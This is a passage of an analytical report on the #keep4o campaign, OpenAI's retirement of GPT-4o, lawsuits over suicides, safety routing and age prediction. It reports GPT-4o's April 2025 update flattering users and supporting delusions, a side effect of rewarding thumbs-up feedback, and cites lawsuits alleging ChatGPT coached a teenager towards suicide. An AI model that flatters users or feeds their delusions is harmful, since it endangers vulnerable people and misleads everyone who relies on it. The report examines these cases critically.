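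According to 量子位, the campaign's demands shrank over time, from "give it back" to "don't delete it". The latest demand it reports is a proposal made on 7 October 2026 by a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba. He asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and release only the finished GPT-4o, without its training data or methods. A related protest began in November, when OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) makes similar arguments about choice and accessibility but is a separate campaign.

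### The first nine days

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the campaign began. It covers the 1,482 English posts, from 381 accounts, that X's search service returned for the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people independently read every post and marked it for ten possible signs of dependence, such as handing tasks over to the model or treating it as a companion.

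About 13 per cent of posts expressed practical dependence and about 27 per cent emotional attachment, but the exact shares depend on how the signs are grouped. The list of practical signs, for example, includes one-sided emotional bonding, which most readers would put under attachment. In the appendix, 33 per cent of posts treat GPT-4o as more than a tool, while 3.7 per cent mention productivity. It is safer to conclude that attachment was the more common theme than to rely on the 13 and 27 per cent figures.

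Lai then used word lists to test whether users who wrote about losing their choice of model were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Lai scored each post from 0 to 3 for language about lost choice, with 1 for a sudden change ("without warning"), 2 for an explicit lack of options ("can't choose") and 3 for coercion ("forced"). Two other lists were used to identify rights-based protest, through words such as "democracy" and "user control", and relational protest, through words such as "grief" and "betrayal".

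Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned lost choice (a score of at least 1) and in 14.9 per cent of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Relational protest showed no such pattern, with a ratio of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) for posts that scored 2 or 3.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
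|---|---|---|---|
| None or mild (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The percentages for rights-based protest correspond to 210, 6 and 16 posts. People who wrote plainly that they could not choose were no more likely than everyone else to talk about rights, so the effect comes almost entirely from the 31 posts with coercive language. At the ordinary rate, about five of those 31 would have contained rights language, so the finding depends on roughly eleven extra posts. Lai treats the jump at the top of the scale as only suggestive.

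The result fits a psychological tendency called reactance, in which people push back when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom. But it is only an association between two kinds of wording in the same post. OpenAI had removed the model for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of users who kept their choice. Someone who already saw the removal as a violation of rights might pick the word "forced" for that reason, and someone who likes political argument might use both kinds of language about anything. Ten accounts also wrote 28 per cent of all the posts, so a few prolific people could have had a large influence on a group of 31.

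The word lists are another weakness. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" is an example of rights language, so one phrase could seemingly count as both, although Lai reports keeping the lists separate to avoid this. The lists also missed most of the posts that mentioned lost choice. They matched under 6 per cent of posts, while the two readers found some mention of lost choice in about 45 per cent of the same posts, going by the accuracy figures in the appendix. Hundreds of posts in the comparison group therefore complained about lost choice in words that weren't on the lists.

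Lai calls the results associations in the analysis, but in the abstract describes lost choice as a "key catalyst" of collective protest, a stronger claim than the data support. The #keep4o movement went further, telling journalists that a user "whose agency is violated" is twice as likely to join the resistance. The study cannot show what makes people join, because everyone in the sample was already posting under the campaign's hashtag.

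### The campaign's own evidence

*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected 645 usable responses in December 2025. Duchesne and Xu disclose that they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Among respondents with a disability or health condition, 65 per cent called the model a significant or essential aid. About 95 per cent of those who had tried to replace it said they had found nothing adequate. Among current users of GPT-4o, 47 per cent said they had gone without support they needed at a critical moment because they worried about rerouting.

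This is advocacy research, and its sample drew on people who were likely to agree with it. Duchesne and Xu advertised the survey under #keep4o and on r/ChatGPTcomplaints, sometimes as a survey about accessibility impacts. People who had moved happily to GPT-5 were unlikely to see it, and disabled users had a particular reason to answer. Duchesne and Xu warn against generalising the results to ordinary ChatGPT users. The report is useful as a record of what some people say they lost, and its questions and code are published for others to check.

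Duchesne and Xu's boldest claim is that GPT-4o's benefit is comparable to that of antidepressants. Survey respondents rated their wellbeing from 1 to 10 for the period before they used GPT-4o and the period when they had stable access to it. Those with conditions recalled an average rise of about four points. How much they relied on the model as an aid accounted statistically for 8.4 per cent of the variation in that rise, a figure Duchesne and Xu compare with results from drug trials. Those trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, whereas the survey only shows that people who consider GPT-4o essential also remember improving more while they used it. People who credit it with their recovery would be expected to report this whether or not they are right.

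Some findings reached the press without their qualifications. A follow-up survey in February covered 110 people, all of whom had a condition and used GPT-4o as an aid. No therapists took part, but about 75 respondents answered a question about their therapists' opinions. Of these, 47 per cent said their therapist had a positive view, and none said their therapist was worried. The #keep4o movement at one point attributed the 47 per cent figure to "surveyed users" in general.

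The campaign's other main source is a collection of 61,846 original posts that Wu, an independent researcher, gathered for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The posts appeared under the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The #Keep4o Community had already used earlier tallies from this collection in its case file. The collection covers a much longer period than Lai's study and is not limited to English, but it still includes only people who chose to use the hashtag.

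GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only its sorting of users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o, by comparing how five models and one human reader classified 200 posts. They agreed reasonably well on the main categories. The tallies have also changed a good deal, with the number of posts citing the lack of an adequate replacement rising from 2,551 in the May case file to 6,448 in Wu's August paper. The broad order of the categories is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

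### Five complaints under one hashtag

The demand to "keep 4o" combined several grievances, and restoring the model would not settle all of them. Wu found that, among posts that made any demand, 46 per cent demanded accountability from OpenAI and 42 per cent demanded access.

Some people objected to losing GPT-4o as a tool. They had adjusted long sequences of prompts to suit it, or had settled into a way of writing or studying with it. Personal help and shared working history appeared in 11 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model. A longer transition would address much of this complaint, as would continued API access for people with the skills to use it.

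Lost companionship was a more common reason, with trust and the continuity of a relationship appearing in 37 per cent of posts that gave one. One user, who called the model Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study testing whether later models had become colder, describes the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That contrast is too sharp, because users can be right that a chatbot's manner has changed even if the newer model scores just as well for empathy.

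The same study cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the strength of the protest is weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users. It doesn't prove harm either, because people also fight to keep things that help them.

The complaint about broken promises does not depend on users' attachment to GPT-4o. After the first removal, Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. In late October 2025, he said OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. Three months later, the company gave users 15 days' notice. The #keep4o movement alleges that the assurances were a trick to sell subscriptions over the holidays, but its evidence is mostly a sequence of dates. OpenAI could have changed its plans in those three months and broken its promise without having meant to deceive anyone when it made it.

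Concealed changes caused a different kind of distrust. Users who selected GPT-4o but got answers from another model could not object or leave until they had worked out what was happening. About a fifth of the posts that contained a demand opposed this rerouting or other changes to the model's behaviour. Telling users about such changes would address part of the complaint, even if the safeguard stayed in place.

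Many campaigners felt that OpenAI looked down on them. During the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 93 per cent of the 332 GPT-4o users who knew of the demonstration found it offensive or uncomfortable. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". According to the #keep4o movement, another employee advertised a "funeral celebration" for the model on the day of its retirement. About 13 per cent of posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of users as addicted, deluded or fake. Only about 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress, although money had been a prominent complaint among Replika's users.

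### How far the campaigners speak for GPT-4o's users

None of the sources here randomly sampled GPT-4o users. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of users chose the model each day, which would be 800,000 people based on the campaign's figure of about 800 million total ChatGPT users. The true number was lower, probably in the hundreds of thousands, because OpenAI's percentage refers to daily users. The accounts that posted under the hashtag over eight months would be a small fraction of these people, as would the signatories of the largest petition.

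Campaigners object that the percentage is misleading, and they are partly right. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and *Save GPT-4o* complains that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models. The figure understates how popular the model was among people who had a real choice. It also misses people who selected it once a week for a particular purpose. Counting only people who had a real choice would raise the percentage, but not the number of people who chose GPT-4o on a given day.

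Activity in the campaign was uneven. In Lai's sample, 55 per cent of accounts posted once, while the busiest posted 79 times. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten original posts each. The #Keep4o Community claims more than a million posts in total, but we cannot tell from that total how many people wrote them.

The campaign's evidence is most likely to leave out people who used GPT-4o casually, people who were content after switching to a newer model, and people GPT-4o harmed. Some upset users will also have stayed silent, especially if they were embarrassed about a relationship with a chatbot. The evidence shows that some users lost something they relied on and that OpenAI's conduct made this worse for them, but it cannot show how common either experience was. OpenAI's records of who selected GPT-4o, how often and for what could narrow the range of estimates considerably, but its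 announcement gave only one percentage.

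## Restoring a model, then retiring it: OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed decisions about GPT-4o twice in 2025 after users complained. In April, users said an update had made the model too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In August, users objected when OpenAI removed the model, and the company restored it for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

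### The flattering update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model began to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Sam Altman announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

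OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's flattery to its training. To shape a chatbot's manner, the company has the model write answers, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new measure probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful separately but together weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check.

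Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later said this had been the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly broke OpenAI's own rules. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has a section against flattery.

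In this case users wanted more restraint, and they got it within days. Yet the trial users had apparently preferred the flattering version, so the preferences OpenAI found depended on how and when it asked. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply, which is a poor guide to whether a month of such replies is good for them. The reversal was also easy because the update had lasted less than a week, so few people had time to grow attached to it.

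OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle changes in advance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* added that users would be able to choose from several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

### The removal and return of August 2025

Three months later, OpenAI removed eight models from the consumer version of ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Old conversations opened with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. OpenAI partly wanted to remove a confusing menu, since GPT-5 could automatically select which underlying model should answer.

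This removal was probably not a wellbeing safeguard. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it described GPT-5 as less sycophantic. But it removed coding and reasoning models at the same time, and it agreed to bring GPT-4o back a day later. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o mainly to protect people, it would probably have resisted the backlash for longer.

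Reports differ on when GPT-4o returned, partly because Altman announced the return in stages. On 8 August, he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would restore the model for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the announcement to 10 August. On 12 August, Altman wrote that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users by default. Free users did not get it back, though it had been the standard model for many of them.

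Many users had found GPT-5 cold, and in mid-August OpenAI also gave it a warmer tone, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said its tests showed no increase in flattery. It later credited GPT-4o's users with shaping the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These changes reached far more people, including free users, than the restoration of GPT-4o did.

### Altman on attachment and adult freedom

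Altman wrote in a post on X on 10 August that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. He presented the rest of the post as his own current view, not as company policy.

He argued that most users can tell reality from fiction or roleplay but a small percentage cannot, and that a chatbot should not reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He thought this extreme case was fairly easy to judge and worried more about subtler ones. In those, he said, OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", though this would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted.

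He did not consider heavy use harmful in itself. If people got good advice and became more satisfied with their lives over several years, he would be proud of the product even if they relied on it a lot. He would consider it bad if ChatGPT made people feel better after each chat but drew them away from their long-term wellbeing, however they defined it, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to.

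Most of this is what philosophers call soft paternalism, which limits a person's choices only to correct ignorance or impaired judgement, whereas hard paternalism overrides a choice the person understands. Altman's phrase "what they really want" could justify either. A chatbot that asks whether late-night chats are helping leaves the decision to the user. But if OpenAI removes the option because it decides the user's real interest lies elsewhere, it has overridden the user, even if it describes the result as the user's own wish.

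OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, although Altman's test depends on how each person's life is going. A subscriber in the middle of a manic episode could therefore select the model, while a free user who had written short stories with it for a year could not. Replika's cut-off date in 2023 had the same flaw, since it also ignored how each user was doing.

There was already some evidence of the danger Altman described. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, cited by Platformer, found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The analysis shows that the problem existed but not how common it was, because people choose which chats to post.

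Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, which he made on 12 August, did not specify a number of days.

### The lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Two weeks later, on 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that spring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents say ChatGPT cut their son off from the people close to him and coached him towards suicide.

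OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that it had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The number of referrals does not settle whether ChatGPT was responsible, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in its other messages.

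Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation was that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In a petition asking for one judge to handle the cases together, the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed features including a memory full of intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery and round-the-clock availability. Many of GPT-4o's defenders valued some of these same features, including its warmth and its memory of them.

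A California judge granted the petition on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which covers twelve cases and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Soelberg's own estate has sued in federal court, where OpenAI failed to stop the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

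The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, whereas someone who sues over a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that the company made design choices that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these are product defects.

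State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas joined them later that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. OpenAI answered that it has strong protections for young people and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

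The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring many of the private suits, says the coordinated litigation is about GPT-4o's design and deployment. But one of its newest cases probably involves a newer model, if the dates in the complaint are right. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that Mathias began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, about six weeks after GPT-4o had left the standard app. No court has tested the allegations, but they are a reason to doubt that retiring GPT-4o removed the danger.

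### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026, when it was already facing the first of these suits, and retired the model on 13 February. Its main stated reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability GPT-4o's users had asked for, that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and that retiring old models would let the company concentrate on those most people used.

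In the announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style. This makes the restoration sound like a transition period. Altman set no end date at the time, but he said that usage would determine how long the model stayed. Retiring it for low usage was therefore consistent with what he said, though the length of notice is harder to defend.

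OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, although Altman had personally promised them plenty. Users of GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which left ChatGPT on the same day, had more notice. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, a reasoning model, though it described both as little used. Platformer had argued after the August protest that people deserve at least several months. Officials' reported private worries about harm might explain the short notice for GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not give safety as a reason.

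Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users, and developers kept some versions through the API. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that GPT-4o has gone from ChatGPT but also lists it among the older models that administrators can switch on. The list is probably out of date, since OpenAI states elsewhere that GPT-4o was retired from every plan after 3 April.

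OpenAI offered everyone else personality controls, which let them choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The day before the retirement, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) predicted that these controls would probably not satisfy GPT-4o's most loyal users.

That prediction was well founded, because the controls adjust the manner of a new model and do not bring back the old one. A section that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in October 2025 also limits what they can do. It discourages language likely to isolate people or encourage emotional reliance, even when the user sees the chatbot as a companion. The section is at the "root" level, so no user or developer instruction can override it. A user can ask for a friendlier ChatGPT, but the friendliness is supposed to stop short of what some people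 had valued in GPT-4o.

OpenAI also changed the models that replaced GPT-4o. On 10 February, three days before retiring GPT-4o, it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". On 11 March, it removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it said it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's users, from ChatGPT. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 the day GPT-4o was retired would have had to switch again 26 days later.

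### What the 0.1 per cent figure measures

OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many people used ChatGPT daily, so the number of people in the 0.1 per cent can only be estimated. If half of roughly 800 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, 400,000 people a day were choosing GPT-4o. The weekly total would then have been between 400,000, if the same people chose it every day, and 2.8 million, if different people did each day. It was probably much nearer the lower number, because people who go out of their way to select an old model tend to use it regularly.

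Critics object that OpenAI had kept the 0.1 per cent figure low with a paywall and a default setting. The paywall certainly matters, because the figure is a share of all daily users, including free users, who had no choice of model. If 5 per cent of daily users were subscribers, the figure would equal 2 per cent of subscribers; if 10 per cent were, it would equal 1 per cent.

The effect of the default is harder to measure. Subscribers got GPT-5 or one of its successors unless they picked another model, and many people never change a default. But GPT-4o had benefited from the same habit before August 2025. Willison pointed out that many users stayed with it then because they found the menu confusing. Its earlier popularity is therefore no better a measure of preference than its later decline. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it also made the model easier to find than other old ones by listing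 it in every subscriber's menu by default, while o3 and GPT-4.1 required an extra setting.

If 2 per cent of subscribers used GPT-4o but 10 per cent preferred it, the default would have had to put off four out of every five people who preferred it. For a majority to have preferred it, the default would have had to put off 24 out of every 25. The first is conceivable, but the second is very unlikely among subscribers who had followed months of publicity about the model. The critics are right that the figure understates demand, but they have not shown that most subscribers preferred GPT-4o.

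A small share of users does not by itself justify retiring a model. Several hundred thousand people is a lot to disappoint at two weeks' notice, and those who had kept choosing GPT-4o for six months were probably the ones who would miss it most. The small share does support OpenAI's point about cost, because the company had to keep a separate model running for few customers. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who used it. Their liking the model doesn't show that either, since trial users had also liked the April update.

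### What users won and what OpenAI never conceded

| What users obtained | Who benefited | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the flattering update | All ChatGPT users | OpenAI never reinstated the update |
| GPT-4o back in the menu | Paying users | About six months, to 13 February 2026 |
| Warmer successors and personality controls | All users, to varying degrees | Continuing, though the models keep changing |
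| GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT | Business and education customers | Until 3 April 2026 |

API access does not belong in the table because OpenAI had never withdrawn it. The longer notice for o3 and GPT-4.5 might belong there, but OpenAI has not linked it to the protests.

OpenAI has admitted that it should not have launched the April update, that it removed GPT-4o too suddenly in August, and that the model had sometimes missed signs of delusion. It has never accepted that users have a right to keep a model they depend on. It did not restore GPT-4o to free users, agree to keep it permanently for anyone, or release its weights. In court, it has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It also has not said publicly that it retired GPT-4o to protect people, a reason users could have examined and disputed.

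## Rerouting sensitive chats and sorting users by age: ChatGPT

OpenAI said it made two other changes to ChatGPT for safety. In September 2025 it began passing emotional messages to more cautious models, whatever the user's age. In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18, so that it could restrict teenagers and give adults more freedom.

### How safety routing worked

OpenAI announced safety routing on 2 September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. ChatGPT's router already sent harder questions to slower reasoning models. OpenAI planned to use the router for some sensitive conversations too, such as those with signs of acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The company said its reasoning models applied safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

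By the last weekend of September, ChatGPT was classifying messages sent to GPT-4o and using a different model to answer those that seemed sensitive or emotional. This was either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 meant for such topics, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to The Decoder. The switch lasted for one message and ChatGPT disclosed it only when asked, so a user could be moved to another model and back without noticing. The substitute's replies presumably stayed in the thread, where GPT-4o would then treat them as its own.

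On 3 October, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages written to GPT-4o or another non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, its fast everyday model, instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant and said it now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did and answered faster, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the previous GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 27 per cent of the time and the retrained one 92 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the percentages don't describe ordinary chats.

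### The complaint about consent

Many users who objected were paying for a choice of models. One user quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become "UI theater". Nield found no way to turn the routing off. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that other users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, though many experts and users welcomed the change.

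*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), published by a ChatGPT user, made the most detailed case against the router. Lex examined the technical data attached to 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. The selected model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Lex concluded that affection towards a persona could trigger the switch without any sign of distress, and argued that supplying a different model from the one the user selected might break consumer law.

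The pair of prompts is suggestive, but it is only one comparison from one person's chats, and earlier messages may have influenced the router. The data also don't indicate whether the new model's answer was worse, only which model answered. Lex's word "undisclosed" is partly unfair, since OpenAI had announced its plan nearly four weeks earlier. But the announcement gave acute distress as its example, while OpenAI's Nick Turley described the system in use as covering "sensitive and emotional topics". Even a careful reader of the announcement would not have expected a cheerful compliment to change the model.

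Some of these switches were probably false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October that about 1 in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 5 in 10,000 showed signs of suicidal thinking. When a problem is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more harmless messages than dangerous ones. OpenAI compared its own measurements to tests for rare diseases and said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

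But OpenAI may have intended to reroute some of the affectionate messages. It treats emotional reliance, meaning attachment or dependence that may harm a user's life or relationships, as a safety problem alongside psychosis and suicide. If the router was designed to detect early signs of reliance, Lex's compliment to Nexus was the kind of message it was meant to catch. A more accurate classifier would then not satisfy Lex, because Lex and OpenAI disagree about whether affection for a chatbot needs a safeguard.

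There is reasonable evidence that the switch helped people who really were in trouble. Mental health clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the October model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The comparison doesn't show the drawbacks of the switch for people who were fine.

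### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

Turley publicly replied to the complaints by comparing safety routing to the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models. The comparison explains how routing works but doesn't address consent. A user who gets a slower, more careful answer to a maths problem has usually got what they wanted, whereas many GPT-4o users had specifically chosen not to talk to GPT-5.

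A visible label on each rerouted reply would have ended the secrecy. But some people would have learned to word their messages to avoid the router, and others might have felt that ChatGPT had diagnosed them. Lex already thought the talk of "acute distress" implied that every rerouted user was a potential crisis case.

OpenAI later gave users more control over the other kind of routing, which sent hard questions to reasoning models. In December 2025 it stopped doing this automatically for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, saying it wanted "to maximize choice". Cost was probably also a factor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router had raised the use of these expensive models among free users from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. According to the article, the change also ended the routing of distressed users.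 They probably lost little, because OpenAI had been sending such messages to GPT-5 Instant since October and a newer Instant model now answered these users by default.

OpenAI made the same change for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, and said in the announcement that ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety. A year after the protest, the company had stopped automatically switching models based on the difficulty of a request but kept automatic switching for safety, including for paying adults.

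### How OpenAI ranked safety, freedom and privacy

OpenAI's chief executive set out three principles in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), published on 16 September 2025, and acknowledged that they conflict. On privacy, he argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to conversations with doctors and lawyers, with exceptions such as human review when someone's life is at risk. On freedom, he wanted adults to be able to use ChatGPT as they wished within very broad limits, including for flirtatious talk or help with a story that depicts a suicide.

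For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in fiction. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

Altman put safety first only for teenagers, but this ranking also affects adults, because OpenAI has to sort all its users by age to apply different rules to teenagers. Altman said ChatGPT would use the under-18 rules when it was unsure of a user's age, and that OpenAI might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. He called this a privacy compromise for adults but a "worthy tradeoff". *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here's what to know* (Parker, 2025) described the planned product more bluntly as a version for teenagers and any adults OpenAI couldn't verify.

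### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Age prediction began on 20 January 2026 and was due to reach the European Union within weeks. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals as the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a person talks about.

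ChatGPT puts users who say they are under 18 straight into the teenage version, but it may also put users who state an adult age there. It predicts age from indirect signals, so a maths teacher who opens an account in September and uses it after school might look much like her pupils. OpenAI had conceded in *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. OpenAI can also revise a prediction, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may receive an email saying that their account now has teenage protections.

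An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age, so verification is the main way for an adult to avoid having their behaviour analysed for signs of youth. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticised OpenAI for calling the process fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric.

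In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. But by November, an adult whom ChatGPT had placed in the teenage version from the start might have no immediate way to do so. Adults whom a new prediction had moved out of the adult version could verify their age at any time. Verification was not available for every account, and a fault in the mobile apps showed the option to people who couldn't use it.

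### The cost of each error

An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager loses romantic, sexual and violent roleplay, along with some other features. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a companion may be unable to continue the relationship as before until Persona confirms their age. A novelist may no longer get help with a violent scene.

A teenager whom ChatGPT misclassifies as an adult gets the adult rules and has no reason to report the mistake. Parents may be unable to correct it. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can verify their age, and parents lose their controls when an account becomes an adult one. OpenAI will therefore probably get far more complaints about restricted adults than about unprotected children, and if it adjusted the system in response to complaints alone, it would treat more children as adults.

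An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between missing minors and wrongly flagging adults. Suppose a million people have registered as adults, but 5 per cent of them (50,000) are minors, and OpenAI can choose between two settings. The lenient setting misses 12 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the adults, while the strict one misses 4 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. None of these rates was measured on the current system, although the 12 per cent matches a figure the press reported for an earlier stage of OpenAI's work.

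| Assumed setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6,000 | 28,500 | 39% |
| Strict | 2,000 | 95,000 | 66% |

The strict setting protects 4,000 more minors and restricts 66,500 more adults, or about 17 adults for each extra minor. If 60 per cent of the wrongly flagged adults verify their age, 57,000 people have to show Persona their face or a document, and the 38,000 who can't or won't verify stay in the teenage version. The balance also depends on how many minors lie about their age. If only 1 per cent of the accounts belonged to minors, adults would make up 91 per cent of the accounts the strict setting flagged.

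Restricting seventeen adults to protect one child may still be worthwhile, since an adult who can fix the mistake in two minutes loses little and a suicidal 14-year-old might lose a great deal. But this argument holds only if the appeal is available and people are willing to use it.

### Adult mode and the expert council

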